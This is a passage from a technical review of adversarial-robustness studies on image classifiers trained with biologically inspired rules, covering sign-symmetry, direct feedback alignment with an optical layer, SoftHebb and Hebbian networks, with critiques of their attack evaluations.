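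Averaged over all 18 comparisons (576 images per rule if each cell holds 32), accuracy under attack is 27.8% for BP, 26.9% for frSF, 24.1% for uSF and 24.0% for brSF. BP had the highest accuracy outright in four of the 18 comparisons, about what chance would give among four equal methods. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit from sign-symmetry, but an advantage as large as the 71.88 points the same study reports under gradient attacks would have been obvious even in 32 images.

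On MS COCO, the BP-tuned ResNet-18 scored 53.12% on clean images and 68.7% under the Boundary Attack, which is impossible if both figures come from the same images and the attack leaves misclassified images unchanged. The uSF version scored 18.7% under the Boundary Attack (6 images) and 68.7% under HopSkipJump (22 images). If the two attacks had the same limit, that gap is too wide to be sampling noise. HopSkipJump probably missed existing adversarial examples, so its 68.7% should not count as robustness.

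Both attacks search for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, so accuracy under attack also depends on the largest perturbation the evaluator accepts. Without a cap, the Boundary Attack would always reduce accuracy to 0%, because it starts from an image that the network already misclassifies. Berriche and colleagues report neither the cap nor the number of queries used for these tables.

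### Attacks tailored to the rules

Berriche and colleagues call for attacks designed for biologically plausible rules because they consider the present comparison unfair. The comparison favours sign-symmetry, because only the BP networks were attacked using their exact gradients.

Lin and Sengupta's hybrid attack is the kind of attack called for, and it does not depend on the learning rule that produced the weights. They tested it on FA, DFA and LE but not on sign-symmetry, so it has not yet been tested on the fine-tuned networks of Berriche and colleagues.

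*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) tests a network of oscillating units, pretrained by prediction, with AutoAttack, PGD at several strengths, Square and transfer attacks. Accuracy fell from 86.81% on clean inputs to 81.81% under Square and 76.63% under a version of AutoAttack for randomized networks. Square is expected to be the weaker of the two when gradients are informative. However, unlike Square, the L-infinity transfer attack from a ResNet-50 surrogate pushed accuracy below the AutoAttack figure, so the paper does not treat that figure as a worst case.

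*Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations* (2026) uses FGSM and PGD to compare its own learning rule with BP, and reports that accuracy declines more gradually in the bio-inspired networks under FGSM. A transfer attack from the already trained BP network would take little extra compute and would test whether the bio-inspired networks are more robust or their gradients are just less useful for constructing attacks.

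## Direct feedback alignment with hidden optical parameters

Lin and Sengupta's hybrid attack works only if the attacker can read the target's forward weights. In *Adversarial Robustness by Design through Analog Computing and Synthetic Gradients*, Cappelli, Ohana and colleagues (2021) built a network that resists this attack because one of its layers is an optical device whose weights are not stored anywhere. They trained the layers below the device with a DFA signal. They also tested which part of this defence was responsible for which kind of robustness.

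### A layer made of scattered light

The device is the Optical Processing Unit (OPU) of the French company LightOn, which Brossollet, Cappelli and colleagues (2021), in *LightOn Optical Processing Unit*, present as the first photonic AI accelerator on the market. An array of tiny mirrors imprints a vector $z$ of zeros and ones on a beam of coherent light. The beam passes through a scattering material, such as a white polymer layer, and a camera records the brightness of the pattern that comes out:

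$$m = \lvert U z \rvert^2 .$$

The matrix $U$ describes how the material scatters light. Its entries are complex numbers that behave like independent draws from a Gaussian distribution. They stay fixed, but nobody chose them and the device does not output them. The camera measures only the intensity of $Uz$, which loses the phase, and rounds each value to 8 bits. $U$ can have up to a million rows and a million columns.

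Cappelli and colleagues call this protection parameter obfuscation. Earlier defences that hid the gradient left the attacker with all the weights, but here the attacker lacks the parameter values that a BPDA substitute should contain.

They put the OPU into VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, in place of the middle one of its three fully connected layers. If $h$ is the output of the convolutional layers, the top of the network computes

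$$z = \mathrm{bin}(W_a h), \qquad m = \lvert Uz\rvert^2, \qquad \hat y = \mathrm{softmax}(W_b\, m),$$

where $\mathrm{bin}$ turns each entry into 0 or 1. Backpropagation cannot cross this block, because $\mathrm{bin}$ has no useful derivative and $U$ is unknown. In the hybrid training method, $W_b$ learns from its ordinary gradient, and $W_a$ receives $Be$, the output error sent through a fixed random matrix. Backpropagation then carries this signal down through the convolutional layers. Only one link in the chain departs from BP, which probably explains why the network, called VGG-OPU, matched the clean accuracy of an ordinary VGG-16.

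The DFA networks of Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout, which used direct feedback at every hidden layer, lost far more accuracy. Results for VGG-OPU therefore apply to a network trained mostly with BP.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

In the white-box tests, the attacker ran 50 steps of PGD. To get around the OPU, the attacker could either reuse the hybrid training signal or use BPDA, replacing the binarization with a smooth tanh and $U$ with a new random matrix. The white-box and transfer attacks used a real OPU, and the query attacks used a simulated one.

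| Attack | Measure | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box PGD | accuracy compared with VGG-16 | 20 to 40 points higher | 20 to 40 points higher |
| NES, 15,000 queries | attack success | about 5 points lower | about 1 point lower |
| Bandits, 15,000 queries | attack success | about 10 points lower | about 1 point lower |
| Parsimonious, 15,000 queries | attack success | 70%, down from 100% | 76%, down from 100% |
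| PGD transferred from a BP-trained VGG-16 | accuracy compared with VGG-16 | 15 to 45 points higher | 3 to 10 points higher |

The white-box row compares the two networks under different attacks, because PGD used the exact input gradient against VGG-16 and an approximation against VGG-OPU. At the largest perturbations, VGG-16's accuracy fell to zero, while VGG-OPU's stayed above chance.

Cappelli and colleagues found that attacks using BPDA worked no better than attacks using the DFA signal, and concluded that parameter obfuscation makes the network robust by design. But a fresh random matrix is a poor substitute for $U$, because it shares only its distribution with $U$. The DFA signal is at least related to the network, because it was used to train $W_a$ and the layers below.

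An attacker can do better without knowing $U$ at all. The exact gradient at the binary layer is

$$\nabla_z L = 2\,\mathrm{Re}\!\left[\,U^{\top}\!\left(\overline{Uz}\odot W_b^{\top} e\right)\right],$$

where the bar denotes the complex conjugate. The attacker can measure what this expression is meant to predict. He flips one entry of $z$, runs the OPU, and notes how the loss changes. With the 512 binary inputs of the white-box tests, 512 runs give the effect of every flip, and ordinary backpropagation with a tanh surrogate carries the result down to the pixels. A 50-step attack would need about 25,600 extra OPU runs per image. This proposal follows from the structure of the network and has no published test. It requires permission to send chosen inputs to the device, which an attacker who controls the host computer would have.

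### The three query attacks

NES, short for natural evolution strategies, estimates the gradient from scores. The attacker adds random noise $\delta_i$ to the image, asks for the loss each time, and averages the noise vectors weighted by the losses:

$$\nabla_x L \approx \frac{1}{\sigma N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \delta_i\, L(x + \sigma\delta_i).$$

With $N = 50$, the budget of 15,000 queries allows at most 300 such estimates. If the loss is locally linear and its constant part cancels, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about $1/\sqrt{1 + d/N}$, or 0.13 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image. The bandits attack saves queries by assuming that neighbouring pixels and successive steps have similar gradients.

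The parsimonious attack shifts each block of pixels by $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ and searches for the best combination by switching blocks, without estimating a gradient. All three attacks could change each pixel by at most 8/256 on a 0-to-1 scale. The parsimonious attack was by far the strongest and fooled the undefended VGG-16 on every image the network had classified correctly.

VGG-OPU's 30% survival rate under this attack is the best evidence for the defence as a whole, because the attack needs neither $U$ nor a backward pass, but it is still only an upper bound on robustness. The white-box and query results cannot be compared to check for gradient masking, because the white-box tests used a 512-input OPU and pixels scaled from −1 to 1, while the query tests used a 2,000-input OPU and pixels scaled from 0 to 1.

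### Which part gives which kind of robustness

Hidden parameters cannot explain resistance to attacks that do not use them. Cappelli and colleagues therefore tested the defence's components separately on CIFAR-10. They used the hybrid method to train four kinds of network to similar clean accuracy: one with no optical layer, one with binarization only, one with the random projection only, and one with both.

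Against the bandits attack, hybrid training alone gave no protection. Binarization and projection each lowered the attack's success rate by about 5 points, and the two together lowered it by 20. Against the parsimonious attack, projection alone had almost no effect, binarization alone lowered the success rate by 20 points, and the two together lowered it by 40. According to the paper, DFA approximates backpropagation with noisier gradients, and that noise has little effect on the finished network.

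In the conference version, *Adversarial Robustness by Design Through Analog Computing And Synthetic Gradients*, Cappelli, Ohana and colleagues (2022) instead credit the hybrid training method with features that are robust to both black-box and transfer attacks. The ablation supports this claim only for transfer attacks.

Binarization probably protects the network by making the search for adversarial examples harder. The layers above it receive only zeros and ones, so the scores change only when a perturbation flips at least one bit. Between flips, every query returns the same scores and gives the attacker no direction to follow. Cappelli and colleagues likewise suggest that the binary layer makes the loss harder to navigate. Adversarial examples can still exist when the search fails to find them, so a form of masking can affect gradient-free attacks too. Whatever the explanation, the protection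 came from operations in the forward pass, which could also be used in a network trained with BP and a straight-through estimate for the binarization.

### Transfer: different features or robust features

For transfer attacks, the ablation gave the opposite result. Hybrid training alone accounted for the whole benefit. Adding the projection made the network less robust, adding binarization did no harm, and the full OPU fell in between. Cappelli and colleagues then trained a plain VGG-16 with the hybrid method, kept its convolutional layers, and fine-tuned a classifier with an OPU on top, and the robustness carried over.

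This does not necessarily contradict Akrout's finding that examples made on a BP network fool an FA network, because the networks are very different. Akrout used random feedback throughout a small LeNet, while the hybrid method uses one random matrix near the top of a deep network. Cappelli and colleagues' networks also lost accuracy to transferred examples, but less than a BP-trained VGG-16 did.

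They controlled for accuracy better than most studies of these rules. They attacked only images that the source and the target both classified correctly, and they trained the baseline to the same accuracy as the more accurate of two VGG-OPU networks, about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 72% on CIFAR-100. The less accurate VGG-OPU network, at about 80% and 68%, was even more robust.

The weak point of the transfer test is its source network, a VGG-16 trained with BP. The baseline target was also a VGG-16 trained with BP, which is the most favourable case for transfer, whereas VGG-OPU had less in common with the source. Cappelli and colleagues propose that DFA leads to a different optimum, to which attacks on BP features transfer poorly. If that is the whole explanation, VGG-OPU's advantage comes from its mismatch with the source network, and it would be no harder to fool for an attacker who trained the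 source with the hybrid rule.

| Test on the hybrid-trained VGG-16 without an OPU | If its features are less sensitive | If its features are only different from BP's |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer from a BP source (reported) | Attack weak | Attack weak |
| Transfer from a second hybrid-trained source | Attack weak | Attack strong |
| PGD with the exact input gradient | Robust accuracy above BP's | Robust accuracy about the same as BP's |

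The reported test is the only one of the three that cannot distinguish between the explanations. The other two would take little effort, because without the OPU the network is an ordinary VGG-16 with no hidden weights, and standard PGD could use its exact gradient.

Lin and Sengupta's transfer tests support the view that the features are only different, since exact gradients from surrogates trained with the target's own learning rule produced examples that fooled small FA and DFA networks. The source also matters for networks trained with BP. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) shows that targeted examples, which aim for a chosen wrong class, transfer much better from a source with slight adversarial training, even to quite different architectures. Transfer from a single standard BP network is therefore a weak test of any target.

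### ROPUST: adding the optical layer to robust networks

In *ROPUST*, Cappelli, Launay and colleagues (2021) acknowledged that parameter obfuscation alone falls short of adversarial training, so they combined the two. They took nine already robust networks from RobustBench, froze the convolutional layers, and replaced the classifier with a fully connected layer, a binarization, an OPU with 512 inputs and 8,000 outputs, and a final fully connected layer. They trained this module on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, using DFA for the layer below the OPU. Ten epochs took as little as ten minutes on one GPU.

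They attacked the resulting networks with AutoAttack, again replacing the derivative of the binarization with that of tanh and the transpose of $U$ with a random matrix $R$. They preferred this to a DFA attack because Akrout had found that methods without weight transport produce poor adversarial examples. But $R$ isn't used in training, so attacks that rely on it should be even weaker. According to their charts, robust accuracy rose for all nine networks and clean accuracy fell for only one. The networks also did better against AutoAttack examples transferred from the original networks.

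The ablation used one of the nine networks, a ResNet-18, with a simulated OPU. Against Auto-PGD, removing the binarization or the squared modulus made no difference, but letting the attacker use the true $U$ caused a large drop in accuracy. This is the closest either paper comes to an exact-gradient attack, and it shows that much of the white-box robustness depended on keeping $U$ secret.

Training the module with BP instead of DFA also caused a large drop, although $U$ stayed hidden. Cappelli and colleagues conclude that DFA generates partially robust features. In ROPUST, however, the convolutional layers are frozen, so DFA trains only the one layer below the OPU. The drop may occur because DFA training makes this layer less sensitive, or because $R$ happens to give a more useful attack direction on a BP-trained module. Attacking both versions with the true $U$ would distinguish between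 these explanations.

The ROPUST networks were more robust than the originals to Square, a gradient-free attack, but no part of the defence explained the gain. Robustness to Square still rose when Cappelli and colleagues retrained an ordinary fully connected classifier on unaltered images, with no OPU or DFA. They call this a mystery that deserves further study. The effect also bears on the transfer results, which hardly changed when they removed parts of the defence, because both cases involve a new classifier on top of old features. Adversarial examples made for the old classifier may fail to cross the new one's decision boundary. That would not explain the Square result, because Square queries the new network directly.

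### Recovering the hidden matrix

Parameter obfuscation works only as long as the matrix stays secret. Anyone who can send inputs to the OPU can try to reconstruct $U$ from the recorded intensities, a problem called phase retrieval. Gupta, Gribonval and colleagues (2019) did this on LightOn's own cloud device in *Fast Optical System Identification by Numerical Interferometry*. For one row of $U$, each input pattern corresponds to a point in the complex plane, and the camera measures the point's squared distance from the origin. Sending the difference between two patterns gives the squared distance between their points. Distances to three or more known points determine a new point's position, as in trilateration. The attacker can then use the positions to find the row by solving a linear system.

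Cappelli and colleagues argued in their first paper that recovering the matrix is too slow and imprecise to help an attacker. They cite a relative error of 32% after 72 minutes for a matrix with about $10^4$ inputs and $10^5$ outputs, and estimate that reaching 8% would take 19 hours. However, the 32% is the error Gupta and colleagues measured when they used the recovered matrix to reconstruct unseen images, not the error in the matrix itself. For images of 1,024 pixels, the reconstruction error fell from 10.2% to 6.2% when they used four times as many outputs, although extra outputs add rows to the matrix without making the existing rows more accurate.

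The matrices in the defence experiments were also much smaller than the one in this estimate:

| Matrix | Inputs × outputs | Entries | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box tests and ROPUST | 512 × 8,000 | 4.1 million | under a minute, by extrapolation |
| Smallest matrix of Gupta and colleagues | 1,024 × 32,768 | 33.6 million | 0.97 minutes |
| Largest matrix of Gupta and colleagues | 16,384 × 196,608 | 3.2 billion | 72 minutes |

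LightOn's defence against retrieval is to change the matrix regularly, for instance by changing the wavelength of the light, and then fine-tune the classifier. At the sizes they tested, fine-tuning would take longer than retrieval. But a million-by-million matrix needs about 8 terabytes of storage and, by the method's scaling, would take several weeks to recover. Later methods may shorten that. Ancora, Dominici and colleagues (2021), in *Single-step transmission matrix retrieval for fast imaging through multi-mode fibers*, report a tenfold cut in computing time with fewer measurements.

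The ROPUST paper does include a phase-retrieval attack. Cappelli and colleagues modelled the attacker's matrix as a mixture of the true one and a random one,

$$U' = \alpha\, U \odot M + (1-\alpha) R,$$

where the mask $M$ selects the columns he has recovered and $\alpha$ sets how precisely he knows them. As his knowledge grew, accuracy under attack dropped suddenly, and rather crude knowledge was enough. They then estimated where the method of Gupta and colleagues falls on this scale, and placed it in a region where ROPUST still beat the original networks. Their reason is that phase retrieval finds a matrix that reproduces the OPU's outputs, which may differ from the true $U$.

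That difference should matter less than they suggest. Gupta and colleagues recover each row of $U$ up to a constant phase and a possible complex conjugation, neither of which changes the intensity or the gradient. If a row $u$ becomes $e^{i\varphi}u$, the factor $\overline{uz}$ in the gradient formula acquires $e^{-i\varphi}$ and the two phases cancel. Conjugating the row conjugates the product, but the formula uses only its real part, which stays the same. An attacker who uses the recovered matrix throughout the formula therefore gets the correct gradient at $z$, even if the matrix's entries are very different from those of $U$. Measuring how close the recovered matrix is to $U$ without first correcting for these phases would underestimate the attack. Camera noise would still limit the attack's precision, and no one seems to have run it with a matrix recovered from the device.

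### Who has tested the defence

The first paper lists LightOn as an affiliation for five of its six authors, and ROPUST does so for four of its five. One of them, Florent Krzakala, co-founded the company, according to ActuIA, a French trade publication. The researchers published their code and reported findings that weaken their case, such as the unexplained Square attack result. But they also chose the attacks, and no outside group appears to have published an attempt to break the defence. The device is no longer LightOn's main business. Slides by another co-founder, Daudet (2025), describe a 2021 shift to language models, with hardware kept as internal research.

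Other groups have tested the broader idea that analog hardware protects a network. *Robustness Hidden in Plain Sight* argues that errors in memory crossbars, which multiply by passing currents through stored conductances, disturb the attacker's computation of the exact gradient. Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024), in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, ran such a test on a real IBM chip with a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, without DFA. Their strongest attacker could probe the chip. He recorded the inputs and outputs of each layer, inferred the weights $\hat G$ that best fitted them, and took gradients from a software copy:

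$$\hat G = \arg\min_{G} \sum_{b} \lVert G x_b - \tilde y_b \rVert_2 .$$

His attacks succeeded more often than those built on a general model of the chip, so recovering the actual parameters helped. The chip was still harder to attack than digital hardware. In simulations that varied one noise source at a time, Lammie and colleagues traced the protection to random noise, and found that noise added to a layer's output protected more than noise in the weights for the same loss of accuracy. Averaging over many runs would reduce any of this noise that changes from run to run. The OPU's matrix is fixed until the operator changes it, so an attacker has to recover each matrix only once.

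## Hebbian networks attacked with exact gradients

The hidden layers of a Hebbian network use no feedback weights, so an attacker who can read the network's weights can compute the exact input gradient for standard PGD, without a hybrid attack or a recovered matrix. Weight asymmetry therefore cannot explain any robustness. An attack may still fail for other reasons, such as a saturated activation function or too few steps. Hebbian networks also tend to differ from their BP counterparts in activation function, normalization and use of labels, and any of these could make them more robust independently of the local rule.

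### How SoftHebb learns

The main evidence comes from SoftHebb, a learning rule in which the neurons of a layer compete to respond. Moraitis, Toichkin and colleagues (2021) used it to train a single hidden layer of 2,000 neurons on MNIST.

The layer first divides each image by its Euclidean length, so that the pattern of ink counts and its overall strength does not. Neuron $k$ then computes $u_k = w_k^{\top}x$. Its weight vector also has length one after training, so $u_k$ is the cosine similarity between the image and the weights. A softmax turns the similarities into responses that add up to one:

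$$y_k = \frac{b^{\,u_k + w_{0k}}}{\sum_{l} b^{\,u_l + w_{0l}}}.$$

Here $w_{0k}$ is the neuron's bias, and the base $b$ controls how strongly the neurons compete. Moraitis and colleagues used $b = 1000$ for their main MNIST network. With this base and equal biases, a neuron whose similarity is 0.1 higher than another's responds about twice as strongly, since $1000^{0.1} \approx 2$. An infinite base would give "hard" competition, in which only one neuron is active.

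The weight from pixel $i$ to neuron $k$ changes by

$$\Delta w_{ik} = \eta\, y_k\,(x_i - u_k w_{ik}).$$

The first term is the basic Hebbian product, and the second is a decay that keeps the weight vector at length one. Lepperød (2024) describes Oja's rule, which has the same kind of decay, as a mathematical form of Hebb's theory. SoftHebb adds competition by scaling the whole update by $y_k$, so the neurons that best match an image learn most from it.

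Moraitis and colleagues proved that, if the clusters barely overlap, a neuron's weights have an equilibrium at the normalized average of the images in its cluster. The bias settles at the logarithm of the cluster's share of the data. On MNIST, a neuron might therefore learn the average of many sevens written in a similar style. After this unsupervised stage, the researchers froze the layer and trained a linear classifier on its responses, with labels, for 100 epochs.

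### PGD on handwritten digits and clothing

SoftHebb reached 97.80% clean accuracy on MNIST, and a ReLU network of the same size trained end to end with BP reached 98.65%. This gap is too small to distort the comparison under attack, unlike the gaps between FA and BP on CIFAR-10.

PGD reduced the BP network to about 50% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 16/255$, a change that people hardly notice. SoftHebb fell to about 50% only at 64/255, a quarter of the range from black to white, where the BP network's accuracy was already zero. On Fashion-MNIST, SoftHebb had lower clean accuracy (87.46% against 90.55%), but very small perturbations pushed the BP network below it. SoftHebb also kept more of its accuracy under random Gaussian noise. Gradient masking cannot explain this result, at least, because noise involves no gradient, but a network that tolerates noise may still be easy to attack.

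Moraitis and colleagues also observed that strong attacks on SoftHebb tended to produce images that people would recognize as a different digit, an effect they call deflection. In their example, the attacker starts from a 4. The altered image that fools SoftHebb looks like a 0, while the one that fools the BP network still looks like a 4.

The form of the input gradient makes this behaviour unsurprising. Let $g_k$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to $u_k$, and let $\hat x$ be the normalized image. Differentiating the forward pass gives

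$$\nabla_x L = \frac{1}{\lVert x\rVert}\sum_k g_k\,(w_k - u_k \hat x), \qquad \sum_k g_k = 0.$$

The second equation holds because adding the same amount to every similarity leaves the softmax unchanged. Each $w_k$ looks like an average digit, so the gradient is a sum of some average digits minus others, with a correction for the image itself. An attacker who follows the gradient adds ink where zeros have ink and removes ink where fours have it. In a BP network, neither the rows of $W_1$ nor the perturbation has to look like anything recognizable.

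Deflection does not account for all the lost accuracy. Mądry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on adversarial examples, and it kept 93.2% accuracy on MNIST under 40 steps of PGD at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. Most digits therefore remain recognizable within that limit, so a network that gets half of them wrong at the smaller limit of 64/255 (about 0.25) makes avoidable errors. SoftHebb is more robust than an undefended BP network but much less robust than an adversarially trained one.

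### Weights on pixels that are always blank

Part of the advantage may come from the black margins of the MNIST images. Under BP, the weights from pixel $i$ change in proportion to $x_i$, so if a pixel is black in every training image, its weights keep their random starting values. An attacker can raise that pixel by $\varepsilon$, and the random weights pass the change on to the hidden layer. Under SoftHebb, only the decay term of the update remains when $x_i = 0$, so the unused weights shrink towards zero.

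*Activation Learning by Local Competitions* (2022) compares features learned on MNIST by a different competitive rule and by BP. The local rule's features were near zero at the edges of the image, while the BP features spread over all of it. The paper links this spread to greater susceptibility to attack.

A penalty on large weights would also shrink the unused weights of a BP network, but Moraitis and colleagues list no such penalty among their training settings. Adding one would show how much of the fourfold difference in $\varepsilon$ depends on the margins. The effect could not occur on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no margin that is always black. It is also unlikely to explain the whole difference on MNIST, because the K-means centroids discussed below are zero at the same pixels and were less robust than SoftHebb.

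### Was the attack strong enough?

The attack settings compare well with those in the studies of feedback alignment. Moraitis and colleagues ran PGD from the Foolbox library with 200 steps and five random restarts per image, after checking that 200 steps were sufficient on both datasets. They then tuned the step size, which they report as $\frac{0.01}{0.3}\varepsilon \approx 0.33\varepsilon$, although the fraction equals 0.033. Even at the smaller value, 200 steps could move a pixel across its permitted range more than three times.

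A softmax can cause masking of its own, because its slope disappears when one neuron takes the whole response:

$$\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial u_j} = \ln b \; y_k\,(\delta_{kj} - y_j),$$

where $\delta_{kj}$ is 1 if $k = j$ and 0 otherwise. If $y_k$ is 1 for the winner and 0 for the rest, every entry is zero and PGD has nothing to follow. In this network that should not happen. Pixels are never negative and the learned weights are averages of images, so every similarity lies between 0 and 1. With $b = 1000$ and equal biases, the winner can outweigh any other neuron by at most 1,000 to 1. Against 1,999 others, its share of the response is at most $1000/2999$, or one third. This is a derivation from the published settings, and very unequal biases would weaken it. The digit-like perturbations point the same way, since a useless gradient would not turn a 4 into a 0.

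The linear classifier on top could still be overconfident, in which case rounding would damage the gradient. PGD with AutoAttack's scale-free loss would test for this. A gradient-free attack such as Square would be a broader check, but PGD is the only adversarial attack in Moraitis and colleagues' experiments. Running Square at the same values of $\varepsilon$ would take very little compute on a network with one hidden layer. Until someone runs it, the evidence against gradient masking is good but indirect.

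### What the controls exclude

Moraitis and colleagues tested whether two other unsupervised methods, k-means and principal component analysis (PCA), would give the same robustness. K-means sorts the images into clusters and represents each by its average, called a centroid. PCA finds the directions in which the images vary most. The team used 100 centroids or components as the weights of a hidden layer, trained a classifier on top, and compared the results with a SoftHebb layer of 100 neurons. They also trained a BP network of the same size as the large SoftHebb network, with softmax in place of ReLU.

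| Hidden weights from | Hidden activation | Neurons | Clean accuracy, MNIST | Robustness to PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftHebb | softmax | 2,000 | 97.80% | about 50% at 64/255 |
| BP | ReLU | 2,000 | 98.65% | about 50% at 16/255 |
| BP | softmax | 2,000 | 94.38% | below SoftHebb |
| SoftHebb | softmax | 100 | 91.06% | best of the three small networks |
| K-means | ReLU | 100 | 90.61% | below SoftHebb |
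| PCA | ReLU | 100 | 82.74% | below SoftHebb |

The small networks show that learning the first layer without labels is not enough to match SoftHebb's robustness. They do not isolate the effect of the Hebbian rule, because the activation function also changed. Moraitis and colleagues first tried K-means and PCA with a softmax, but clean accuracy reached only 53.64% and 28.55%, so they switched those networks to ReLU. K-means is the more useful comparison because its centroids, like SoftHebb's weights, are cluster averages. *Hebbian learning with gradients* (2021) notes that Hebbian learning can itself implement K-means. If the two methods learn similar weights, the difference in robustness may come from the softmax.

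The BP network with a softmax remained less robust than SoftHebb, which rules out the explanation that a softmax protects any network. However, it also learned less well, and 300 epochs of training did not close the gap. On Fashion-MNIST it reached only 75.90% accuracy.

Moraitis and colleagues attribute the advantage to the learned representations rather than the activation function. The controls are equally consistent with the advantage requiring both prototype-like weights and competition among them. Two more networks would distinguish these explanations. One would keep the trained SoftHebb weights but replace the softmax with ReLU, which their theory permits. The other would rescale the K-means centroids to unit length and tune the softmax base for them. If the second network matched SoftHebb, the advantage would come from clustering with soft competition, and the biological rule would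 be one of several ways to obtain it.

### Beyond one hidden layer

On CIFAR-10, the same kind of network reached 50.27% clean accuracy, but Moraitis and colleagues report attacks only on the two easier datasets. They explain that MNIST suits the method because its classes form clean clusters of pixels, and that harder datasets will need several layers. This also limits how far the robustness can extend, because the average of many bird photographs is a blur, unlike the average of many sevens, which still looks like a seven. An attacker may be able to move an image towards that blur without making it look like a bird.

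*Hebbian Deep Learning Without Feedback* (2022) extended SoftHebb to deep convolutional networks. It trained each layer and froze it before starting the next, with a single pass through the training images and a supervised linear classifier at the end. According to *Advancing the Biological Plausibility and Efficacy of Hebbian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025), this version reaches nearly 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while Hebbian networks with hard competition still have difficulty matching BP. The 2022 paper mentions adversarial robustness as a property of the earlier shallow networks, but no published study seems to have attacked the deep version. That is now the most useful experiment to run, because the deep version's clean accuracy is high enough for a meaningful comparison with a BP network that stops training at the same error.

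### Krotov and Hopfield's prototypes

The link between prototype-like weights and robustness predates SoftHebb and first appeared in networks trained with BP. Krotov and Hopfield (2017), in *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, studied a network that stores 2,000 memory patterns and classifies a digit by its overlap with each of them. The network raises each positive overlap to a power $n$ before adding up the contributions. An overlap of 1.2 counts 1.44 times as much as an overlap of 1 when $n = 2$, and 237 times as much when $n = 30$. The best match therefore dominates at high $n$, much as it does under a softmax with a large base.

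As $n$ rose, the memories changed from fragments shared by several digits into whole prototype digits, while test error rose only from 1.51% at $n = 2$ to 1.80% at $n = 30$. Krotov and Hopfield then moved each test image along the gradient until it was one small step past the decision boundary with the network's second choice. At high $n$, images at the boundary looked like two digits merged, or one digit with a faint trace of another, while at low $n$ they looked like the original digit with some speckle.

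This white-box attack produced error rates near 100% on every network because it continued, with no perturbation limit, until the label changed. It therefore measured neither robust accuracy at a given $\varepsilon$ nor the average distance to the decision boundary. The numerical evidence comes from a transfer test, in which the network with $n = 30$ correctly classified 97% of the images that fooled the networks with $n = 2$ and $n = 3$. Examples made at $n = 30$ fooled the other two networks, but they also looked like the wrong digit to people.

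The transfer test was lenient, since another network may well correctly classify an image that is one step past the first network's decision boundary. *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024) summarizes the result by saying that the network resists transferred examples but remains vulnerable to its own. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) calls the robustness claims empirically unsupported. That is too harsh on the transfer result but fair for the broader claim, which depends on how a selection of images looks.

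Krotov and Hopfield also found that using high-power activation functions in an ordinary deep network helped less than using the full memory model. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) warns against extending the result to arbitrary networks with steep activation functions. All of these networks were trained with BP, so if prototypes and strong competition do protect a network, a local rule such as Hebbian learning is not needed to produce them.

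### A rule with several biological constraints

Krotov and Hopfield later published a competitive Hebbian rule, which became a baseline in a study from March 2026. In *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations*, Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch compared it with BP and with a rule of their own:

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\, z_j \Bigl(x_i - \sum_k z_k w_{ik}\Bigr).$$

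Here $z_j$ is the activity of neuron $j$. The sum is the neurons' combined reconstruction of input $i$, so each neuron learns only from the remainder, which pushes the neurons towards different features. The output layer combines a version of the same rule with weight perturbation, which makes small random changes to the output weights and moves them in the direction that lowers the error. After each update, the algorithm sets negative weights to zero, so every connection is excitatory.

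The main network had 2,000 hidden neurons and ten outputs, and the researchers trained it on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The constraint to non-negative weights was costly:

| Rule, one hidden layer | MNIST, unconstrained | MNIST, non-negative | CIFAR-10, non-negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP | 98.26% | 94.47% | 36.28% |
| Krotov and Hopfield | 98.54% | 97.98% | not reported |
| New rule | 97.45% | 94.20% | 33.98% |

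To make the MNIST figures comparable, all of them use an output layer trained with backpropagation. When the output layer was trained with weight perturbation instead, the new rule reached 90.77% under the constraint.

Inoue and colleagues attacked the constrained networks with FGSM and with 40-step PGD using a step size of 0.01. The BP network's accuracy dropped sharply under both attacks. The Krotov-Hopfield network's accuracy declined gradually under FGSM but sharply under PGD. The network trained with the new rule kept a stable accuracy under PGD up to $\varepsilon = 0.1$, after which its accuracy declined linearly.

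The network trained with the Krotov-Hopfield rule is the clearest case of a Hebbian network losing its apparent advantage under a stronger attack. A local rule and competition between neurons are therefore not sufficient for robustness to PGD. The network's steep power functions make its loss far from linear, which weakens a single FGSM step.

The positive result for the new rule is harder to judge. All the networks compared had the non-negativity constraint, so the comparison does not show whether the new rule makes a network more robust than a normal BP network with 98% clean accuracy. Inoue and colleagues do not name the dataset behind the attack curves, and they ran no transfer or gradient-free attack. They also normalize the hidden activities and rescale them to between 0 and 1. If the gradient vanishes in either step, that alone could keep the curve flat up to 0.1.

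Inoue and colleagues attribute the Krotov-Hopfield network's weakness to features that memorize whole digits, and say their own rule learns partial patterns that many versions of a digit share. By contrast, researchers attributed the robustness of SoftHebb and the dense associative memory to whole-digit features. The networks differ in activation function, normalization and output layer, so the type of feature alone probably does not determine robustness.

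The same study offers evidence about sparsity, which many authors connect with robustness. About 90% of the weights were zero in both the new network and the constrained BP network, and about 67% in the Krotov-Hopfield network. The BP network was as sparse as the new one but still collapsed under PGD, so sparse weights cannot explain the difference between them. Sparse activity, where only a few neurons respond to each image, is a separate property.

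### Competition trained by gradient descent

Networks with competing units can also learn by ordinary gradient descent, without a Hebbian rule. *Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness* (Panousis, Chatzis and Theodoridis, 2021) replaces the ReLU units of a deep network with small blocks of linear units. In each block, a softmax turns the units' responses into probabilities, and the network samples one winner from them. The winner passes on its response and the others output zero, which makes the activity sparse. Because the winners are sampled, the same image can activate different units each time.

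They adversarially trained WideResNet-34 networks of three widths on CIFAR-10 and compared them with ReLU networks of the same architecture trained on PGD examples in the same way. All attacks used $\varepsilon = 8/255$.

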